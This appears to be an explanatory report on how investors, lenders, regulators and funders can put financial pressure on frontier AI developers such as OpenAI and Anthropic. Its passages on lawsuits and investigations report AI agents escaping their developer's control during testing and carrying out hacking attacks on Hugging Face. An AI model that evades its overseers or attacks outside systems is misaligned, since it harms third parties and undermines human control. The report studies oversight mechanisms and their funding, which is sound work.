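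Suppose a fictional developer, Brackwater AI, could spend $500 million on security and prevent $2 billion of harm to outsiders. A small investor who holds one ten-millionth of its shares would pay $50 of the cost. If she thinks her vote might decide the matter, she has reason to vote for the spending as long as she would give up $50 to prevent $2 billion of harm, as most people would. If she sells her shares instead, the buyer may care less and vote the other way.

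Real votes on AI have been much more modest. The table shows the results of five proposals at large technology companies, none of which passed.

| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Votes held by founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | 21% | Very few |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% | Very few |
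| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17% | About 61% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 43% | Very few |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18% | About 51% |

Shares with extra votes explain much of the low support at Meta and Alphabet. If Mark Zuckerberg cast all his votes against the proposal and every other shareholder voted, about 43% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour (17 of 39 percentage points). The same calculation for Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives about 36%. A similar proposal at Microsoft got only 21%. Outside shareholders at the two founder-controlled companies may therefore have been more worried, but they had no chance of winning.

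These proposals are weak evidence of how much shareholders want safety. They asked for reports, and the boards could have ignored the proposals even if they had passed. Shareholders who want to know more about misinformation may not want to delay a profitable model. Since 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot.

Public investors in Anthropic have even less chance of winning a vote, because the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Amazon and Google will together own about 28% of the company after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*, but almost entirely in nonvoting shares. SEC rules adopted in 2020 also require a shareholder to have held at least $25,000 of voting shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, before submitting a proposal,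 so someone who bought in November 2026 would have to wait until late 2027.

Managers may still respond to a large minority vote, particularly if the same shareholders could vote them out next year. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't vote managers out, so they would have to rely on the vote embarrassing them.

### Selling shares and refusing loans

Investors without useful votes can sell their shares. Selling existing shares takes no money from the company, but if enough investors avoid it, its share price should fall and raising new money should become more expensive. Several economists have tried to measure how much divestment, or selling for ethical reasons, raises a company's cost of capital, which is the return that investors demand.

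Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, first circulated in 2021, that divestment has a tiny effect on a company's cost of capital. When ethical investors sell, other investors have to hold more of the company than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. But the extra return is small, because they can easily hold a little less of similar companies to compensate. Using data on the American market, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that divestment at its current scale raised the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To raise it by a full percentage point, ethical investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen also found no detectable effect on the cost of capital of companies that joined or left a leading ethical share index.

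In a simple model of this kind, the extra return that a shunned company must offer is

m × v² × (1 − r²) × s × f / (1 − f)

Here m is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, v is the volatility of the company's shares divided by the market's, r is the correlation between the company and the rest of the market, s is the company's share of the whole market, and f is the share of wealth held by investors who refuse to own it. Suppose a developer makes up 2% of the market and is twice as volatile, with a correlation of 0.7. If m is 5% and investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to buy, the extra return on its shares is about 0.05 percentage points. On the $79.4 billion that Anthropic raised for itself at the offer price, this would come to roughly $40 million a year. A developer would be unlikely to delay a model to save that much.

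Under the formula, refusing would work better if the investors who refused held more of the wealth. If they held 80% of all wealth rather than 20%, f / (1 − f) would rise from 0.25 to 4 and the extra return would be about 0.8 percentage points.

Banks that stopped lending to coal companies seem to have had a much larger effect. *Can Finance Save the World?*, a 2022 working paper by Daniel Green and Boris Vallée, studies the policies against coal that banks adopted between 2009 and 2021. The policies varied widely in strictness, and companies tend to keep borrowing from the same banks, so Green and Vallée could compare coal companies whose existing lenders had adopted strict policies with those whose lenders hadn't. Companies with strict lenders cut their debt by about a quarter relative to the others and were more likely to close coal plants.

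The two results are compatible because a bank that leaves is much harder to replace than a shareholder who sells. Loans fall due, so a borrower must keep coming back for money, whereas a company never has to buy back its shares. A new lender would also have to learn what the old bank already knew about the borrower, and a coal company has far fewer banks to choose from than potential shareholders. Coal was also a declining business in many countries, so other banks had little reason to replace the ones that left.

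Frontier AI developers also increasingly depend on debt. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. If the suppliers couldn't get it, capacity Anthropic had already contracted for might arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

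Lenders who wanted more safety could use developers' dependence on them. A group of banks might agree to finance a developer's chips only if the developer passed an outside security inspection. But the banks would risk losing business in a growing industry, whereas coal was shrinking when they stopped financing it. Other lenders might gladly take their place while AI is booming. A threat to withhold loans would be more credible in a downturn, when fewer lenders are willing to finance chips.

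### What a stock-market listing changes

Refusing to buy a developer's shares achieves little when demand for them is high, as Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows. Investors ordered more than $615 billion of shares, and Anthropic and its founders sold $93.5 billion in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*. More than half of the nearly 1,200 investment firms that bid got nothing. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately.

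Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* estimates that the IPO increased Anthropic's cash and short-term investments from $131.8 billion to $237.2 billion. If an investor threatened to withhold $10 billion, that amount would equal about 4% of the new total.

Shareholders can now put pressure on Anthropic through its share price. A 10% fall would take about $2 billion off each founder's holding and make it more expensive for the company to pay its staff in shares. But nobody can tell from a falling price what the sellers want. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell 8.5% on their second, and managers could learn nothing about investors' views on safety from either movement.

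Altman has said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 29 September he said listing OpenAI while it was moving to more capable models could press it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. He added that waiting too long would also be bad for the world.

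Altman also had ordinary business reasons to wait, since OpenAI was making large losses. Investors can still put pressure on the company while it is private. Raj reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion privately at the time. The investors in a private round are few enough to negotiate terms, as SoftBank did when it tied part of its money to OpenAI's restructuring. Public shareholders are too numerous to negotiate like this, but they can all sell quickly after disappointing results.

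Dario Amodei argued almost the opposite when Anthropic listed, saying the money made it easier to resist pressure. Both men could be right about their own companies. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so even $79.4 billion would last it less than two years at that rate. It would then have to sell more shares, and the price would depend on how investors viewed its latest delay.

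Investors who care only about money also have reasons to want safety. An accident can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and force a company to stop training. OpenAI's failures in 2026 led it to pause training and cancel a release, and both must have cost it money. If investors expect more such losses, they should pay more for shares in a careful developer.

OpenAI's valuation shows little sign of this. It was $852 billion at the time of the Musk trial, and after the July attack on Hugging Face and a series of pauses, investors were discussing a figure of about $1.4 trillion, an increase of more than half. The company's sales had also grown quickly, so its safety failures may have lowered the valuation without anyone being able to tell.

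Investors also don't bear most of the harm from a serious accident. A shareholder with $1 billion in Brackwater can lose at most $1 billion on those shares, whether the accident does $2 billion or $2 trillion of damage. If a disaster killed everyone, every investment would be worthless, and nobody would gain by having priced the risk correctly.

Investors who own shares in many companies have more reason to worry about safety. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* asks whether developers would avoid harming the rest of their investors' portfolios. Suppose a developer, Brackwater, could add $20 billion to its value by skipping a safety test, but this would add a 1% chance of an accident that destroys $6 trillion of other companies' value. An index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, might own 5% of each. It would gain $1 billion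 from its Brackwater shares and lose $3 billion on average from the rest, so it should want the test, while a founder whose wealth is all in Brackwater would rather skip it.

Index funds, however, are badly placed to push for more safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* reports that investors expect Anthropic to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly. A fund that tracks the index will then have to buy and keep the shares whatever its managers think of the company's safety work, and it can't outvote the founders.

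## Financial levers held by regulators and governments

A government can put financial pressure on an AI developer without owning shares in it. It can oppose a change that investors have made a condition of their funding, fine the company, stop buying from it, or attach conditions to grants and subsidised computing.

| Lever | What the government withholds or takes | From whom | Legal authority |
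|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Its agreement not to oppose a restructuring | OpenAI | State laws on charities |
| Fines | Money the developer already has | Developers covered by the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 | Those two laws |
| Purchasing | Contracts | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Presidential orders and the government's right to choose suppliers |
| Grants | Research money and computing time | Mostly universities | Agencies' power to set conditions on what they give out |

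### How two states could block OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI needed to restructure by the end of 2025 to get all the money SoftBank had promised. But a charity controlled OpenAI, and charities can't dispose of their assets as they please.

California law makes the state's attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets held there, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Either attorney general could have asked a court to stop the restructuring, and a lawsuit could easily have outlasted SoftBank's deadline, so OpenAI wanted both to promise not to object.

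The attorneys general had no money at stake, and most of their leverage came from SoftBank's investment. SoftBank's deadline pressured OpenAI to restructure quickly, which made any delay by the attorneys general more expensive for the company.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers, said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers were arguing for the restructuring, since OpenAI might otherwise fall behind companies with no charitable purpose, but the letter also showed Bonta how much his objection could cost the company.

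OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate. Bloomberg had reported that investors wanted more shares than were on offer in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. OpenAI's account and Bloomberg's could both be true if some investors stayed away while others asked for more than they could get. Either way, the funding did come with conditions.

The attorneys general won their largest concession in May 2025, months before they agreed to anything, when OpenAI announced that its charity would stay in control of the business. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the charity to run programmes in areas such as health care and education instead. The Delaware Department of Justice says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings. Campaigners, former employees and Elon Musk had also opposed the plan, so it is hard to say how much the two officials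 influenced the decision.

This concession may have been a small one for OpenAI. SoftBank's finance chief said after the announcement that, from the investor's perspective, "nothing has really changed". If so, the attorneys general might have been able to win more. But California also stood to lose if OpenAI left the state. OpenAI's first promise in its memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025) is to keep its headquarters in California, and the document mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits.

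### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half before the two sides signed the memorandum in October 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings's office, which obtained nearly the same terms, had hired its own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal.

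The table sets the main terms beside their limits, some of which come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission | Other decisions, such as lobbying, aren't clearly covered |
| Directors | The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove them, up to a third of the board in any year |
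| Releases | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | A 2024 document that sets out the SSC's authority wasn't public |
| Meetings | Senior company staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and foundation directors do so twice a year | The memorandum gives the office no right to inspect models |
| Major changes | The foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker rights over directors or a move out of California | The attorney general gets notice but no veto |

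The SSC's power extends beyond releases. The memorandum requires the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, who can't be a director of the company, may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive any information on AI safety that the directors get.

If the foundation wanted to give up its power to appoint directors, the attorney general would have three weeks to study the plan and decide whether to go to court. He could hire experts at the foundation's expense. The memorandum sets no fines for breaking its terms, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

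### What critics think the public lost

Not For Private Gain judged the final terms much better than OpenAI's December 2024 plan but worse than the old structure. Under the old structure, the charity managed the whole business, and its mission came before profit in every decision. Since the restructuring, the mission has come first only in safety and security decisions.

The charity also lost its claim on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the charity to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any human-level system, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI also dropped a rule that would have given the charity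 any profits above 100 times what investors had put in.

In return, the foundation received shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed, which could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The mission-only rule might not prevent this, because the committee's members could see more money for the foundation as more money for the mission.

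The attorneys general also required a second foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition by appointing Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. The memorandum doesn't require the foundation to give the SSC enough staff and resources, though the website claims it does. But the foundation can demand staff and resources from the company free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what the foundation needs. The foundation could use this power to staff the SSC, though people on the company's payroll might be reluctant to recommend halting its products.

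### Leverage after approval

The attorneys general lost much of their leverage when they agreed not to object, and once SoftBank had paid in full, they could no longer delay its investment. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested their remaining powers.

Bonta announced an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued both the foundation and the company on 16 November.

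The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

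These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, OpenAI cooperated much more in 2025, when it needed something from the state, than it did a year later. Under the memorandum, the quarterly meetings should provide "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but California doesn't seem to have learned from them what it wanted to know about the attacks.

The attorneys general may regain leverage when OpenAI tries to list its shares. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, though it has since put this off until 2027. If OpenAI wanted to weaken the foundation's rights to attract buyers, it would have to give notice, and the attorneys general could again threaten to hold up a deal with a lot of money at stake. A listing that left those rights alone might not need their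 agreement. The SEC would still have to clear the prospectus, but its job is to check what a company tells investors, and a company can sell shares in a dangerous business if it describes the dangers properly.

The attorneys general have no comparable power over Anthropic, because no charity controls it. But California is suing OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses, so the state could bring a similar case against another developer.

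### Fines

Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. For the most capable models, the rules require developers to test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

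Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion. The maximum fine, 3% of that revenue, is about $138 million, or 0.12% of the $112.4 billion in cash Anthropic held in mid-2026. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would take in the amount of the fine in about 18 hours.

Suppose that following a rule would delay a model by six weeks and cost Anthropic 2% of its sales during that time. At its third-quarter rate, that would be about $157 million in revenue. Even if the company were certain to receive the maximum fine, it might lose less by breaking the rule. If it thought it had a 50% chance of avoiding the fine, the expected fine would be $69 million.

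The fine is so small partly because it depends on the previous year's revenue. If a company's revenue grows tenfold in a year, 3% of last year's revenue is 0.3% of this year's. Anthropic's revenue was about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine in 2027 could be at least $1 billion. That would be a much more serious penalty, but still only about 0.4% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic was estimated to hold after its listing.

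The same rule allows a much larger fine for a company with a large older business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted all of it, the maximum fine for the same breach would be about $12 billion, nearly 90 times Anthropic's. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so its maximum fine would be larger even if the two companies' models were equally dangerous.

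California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets much lower penalties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Several violations would cost more, but the law probably relies more on developers wanting to avoid a public finding that they broke their own safety rules.

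California's older unfair competition law could be more expensive for OpenAI. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a company that misleads many people may commit many violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this and a related law, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a court found a million violations by OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could remove the financial gain from breaking the rules, though the profit from careless model testing would be hard to calculate.

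### Restricting sales and development

Regulators may get more from a developer by threatening its sales than by threatening a fine. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe provided 15% of Anthropic's revenue (an illustrative figure), the company would lose about $196 million for each week it couldn't sell there, which is more than the maximum fine on its 2025 turnover.

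Italy showed in 2023 that blocking a product can work quickly. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. But these were much smaller concessions than delaying a frontier model would be, and ChatGPT was only a few months old. European companies have since built AI into their work, so a ban would hurt them too, and a developer may doubt that the Commission would impose one.

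Another weakness is that the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A threat to stop sales, like the SSC's power over releases, might have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

A court order can restrict development directly, though this is formal control rather than leverage. California is seeking money from OpenAI and an injunction against it. Florida has asked a court to stop the company's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If Florida won, OpenAI couldn't just pay a fine and continue, because defying a court order can bring escalating penalties.

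### Government purchasing

Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't meet their conditions. They usually don't need a new law to do this, because they can already choose their suppliers within the rules on fair competition for contracts.

The conditions the US government set in 2025 had little to do with the risks of developing frontier models. In April the White House budget office told agencies to prevent suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without consent. It also required agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, such as those affecting people's rights or safety, and to monitor it afterwards.

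In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Each contract must require the supplier to pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke these rules. Guidance issued that December directed agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as their acceptable use policies and summaries of how their models work. A developer could satisfy all these rules without showing that it can keep its experimental models under control.

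The government could add such a condition, but it would have little leverage, because frontier developers earn very little from selling to it directly. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their products for $1.

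The developers may have wanted future contracts, or the reassurance that government approval gives other customers. Losing that approval could cost them more than the contract is worth. The government can also try to influence its contractors' purchases, as the Department of War did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But a $1 offer can weaken the government's leverage over time, because an agency that comes to rely on a developer's model will find it harder to stop using it.

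Government purchasing may do more good by helping to introduce a new safety feature. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, years before the law required airbags in every new car. An agency could similarly pay a developer to build better monitoring tools, which the developer might then offer to other customers. This would help most with features that other customers also want, and less with measures such as delaying the next model, which few private customers would pay for.

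### The 2014 pause in funding for virus research

Gain-of-function research in biology is the clearest test case for whether a government can control dangerous research by withholding money. This research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and in the most controversial cases makes a virus more contagious or deadly. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, but an accident could start one.

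In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The government needed no new law to do this, because it was only deciding how to spend its own research money.

The pause halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later made exceptions for 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So the government did withhold the money, but its first definition of dangerous research covered a good deal of work that it later allowed.

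This threat met the conditions for leverage unusually well. Academic virologists depend heavily on federal grants and can't easily replace them. The government owned no shares in the laboratories and would lose no revenue if the experiments stopped.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a new review. Before the government decided whether to fund a project that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus, experts would weigh its risks and benefits. The arrangement was similar to a gated budget. But the agency considering a grant decided which proposals to send for review, and it sent very few. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the policy for not making clear which research it covered.

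Neither the pause nor the review applied to privately funded research. In 2014 the government could only encourage scientists with other funding to stop. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it hadn't needed to clear the experiments with NIH because it had paid for them itself, although federal money had helped develop some of the tools.

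The US government has also tried to extend its leverage by attaching funding conditions to whole institutions as well as individual projects. Under another policy from 2014, a US institution that took any federal money for life sciences research had to review all its work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, whoever paid for it. A university with hundreds of federal grants could hardly refuse these terms, but they did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

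In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy to limit research done without federal money, including proposals for legislation if existing powers weren't enough. The government seems to have concluded that it might need a law to control research it doesn't fund.

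### Grants and subsidised computing for AI

Frontier AI developers resemble the private company with no federal grants. Venture capitalists had put $366 billion into California's AI industry in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. If the US government stopped funding AI research, these companies could carry on almost as before.

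A general pause in public funding would hurt universities much more than developers. The US government has run a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, that gives academic researchers access to computing, data and AI models. Some academics use public money to study the dangers of commercial models, and a pause could stop this research while leaving the developers' own work untouched. Grants with safety conditions are still useful for controlling dangerous academic experiments, and public money can pay for safety research that developers neglect.

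To gain leverage over frontier developers, a government would have to offer something they find hard to get elsewhere. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centres. But a guarantee that cut the interest rate on a $35 billion chip loan by two percentage points would save the borrower $700 million a year, about five times the maximum EU fine for Anthropic based on its 2025 turnover.

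A government could require an outside security inspection before guaranteeing a developer's loans, and could require that the inspection also cover the developer's privately funded work. The developer would be most likely to accept in a downturn. Once the government had signed, however, it would have to repay the lenders if the developer failed. This would give it a financial reason to keep the developer's revenue growing, and it might hesitate to delay a model that the developer needed to repay its debts.

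## Who pays the overseers

A government that has guaranteed a developer's loans may be lenient with the developer to protect its own money. An overseer funded by a developer has a more direct reason to be lenient, because the developer can cut that funding after an unwelcome report.

It matters who pays an overseer, but also who chooses it and who decides how much money it gets. American drug companies pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work, but they can't switch to another regulator or stop paying when they dislike a decision. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on that developer to invite it back.

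Suppose that Brackwater AI, the invented developer, hires an auditor who finds a failed safety test. Let k be the chance that Brackwater drops an auditor after a bad report, and W the profit the auditor expects from Brackwater's future business. Let d be the chance that somebody discovers a finding the auditor has hidden, and P what the discovery would cost the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money reports the failed test when

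d × P > k × W

If W is $4 million and k is 0.5, reporting the failure costs the auditor $2 million on average. If P is $10 million and d is only 5%, hiding it costs $0.5 million on average, so the auditor hides it. If someone other than Brackwater chose the auditor, k would fall to zero and the auditor would report the failure. The auditor would also report it if a second team rechecked enough of the work to raise d to 30%, even if Brackwater still chose and paid the auditor.

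### Staff and advisers for safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but its members are part-time directors who need help to judge whether to use that power. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, the OpenAI Foundation can demand staff from the company. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The contract under which the company provides support isn't public.

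The committee may have help that nobody outside OpenAI knows about. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the other directors agree, they are unlikely to have hired a large oversight staff.

The foundation could easily afford specialist staff for the committee. Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Fifty specialists costing $1 million each would take up at most 5% of that spending. The company therefore can't keep the committee short of staff unless the foundation's board, which has mostly the same members as the company's, allows it.

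Paul Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board gave the board more expertise in AI safety but didn't give the SSC a staff, and a year after the agreements, *OpenAI Report Card* still doubted that the committee had enough resources. The agreements also require the company to publish an annual report on its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked that the report include specific figures on the committee's funding, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology, so that outsiders could track them from year to year.

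According to Anthropic, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. Managers therefore can't reward a trustee with shares or easily get an ally appointed. But the trust's share in Anthropic carries no economic rights, as NDTV Profit notes, so it provides no income. If the trustees want their own lawyers or technical advisers, someone else has to pay for them, most likely Anthropic.

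Coverage of Anthropic's prospectus has focused on whom the trustees can appoint, and it is much less clear whether they have their own budget. A trustee who must ask the chief executive to approve an adviser's fee reveals what the trust is worried about before the adviser starts work. A modest fixed budget that the trustees control would avoid this.

US law already lets the audit committees of listed companies set their own budgets. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 puts a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the company's auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and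 other advisers, and the company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee".

The company still pays under section 301, but the committee sets the amount. At OpenAI, by contrast, the SSC must first persuade the foundation's board to demand the resources.

Section 301 covers only audit committees, not the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board or the LTBT. The trust's power over the board has freed Anthropic from one of the usual rules. According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee, and it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Legislators could extend section 301's funding rule to safety committees at frontier developers with a short amendment. The committees would still need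 directors willing to use the money, but those directors could no longer blame the company for not knowing what was going on.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit an independent audit every year, and plants used to choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013).

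The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was higher than plants had usually paid. Engineers then measured the same pollutants again at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

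Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The repeat measurements suggested the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing plausible numbers.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

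The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, as they were most at risk of action by the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because auditors under the new rules got all of them together except the bonus for accuracy, which came later. In terms of the Brackwater example, random assignment lowered k, because an auditor couldn't lose a client by annoying it, and the repeat measurements raised d. The higher fee may also have paid for more careful work. A government that paid auditors from a central pool but never rechecked their work might therefore get much less than the 80% reduction.

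Bond ratings offer some evidence of how payment alone affects judgement. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This suggests that payment alone can bias a judgement, though a borrower that pays can usually also switch to another agency.

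### Payment of AI auditors and evaluators

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who should fund these evaluators, most of which are small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was the problem, as always.

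OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, with four organisations. METR measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their developers, and Transluce studies models' behaviour and the tests that developers use. Goodfire, a company, analyses the inner workings of models.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will take money from OpenAI for the six-week project, which starts in early December. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and workspace. For years, METR has also not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Both organisations rely on donors instead, who can have their own preferences.

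The table compares Transluce's arrangement with the older ones.

| Overseer | Who pays | Who chooses | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor, Gujarat's old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant and the auditor |
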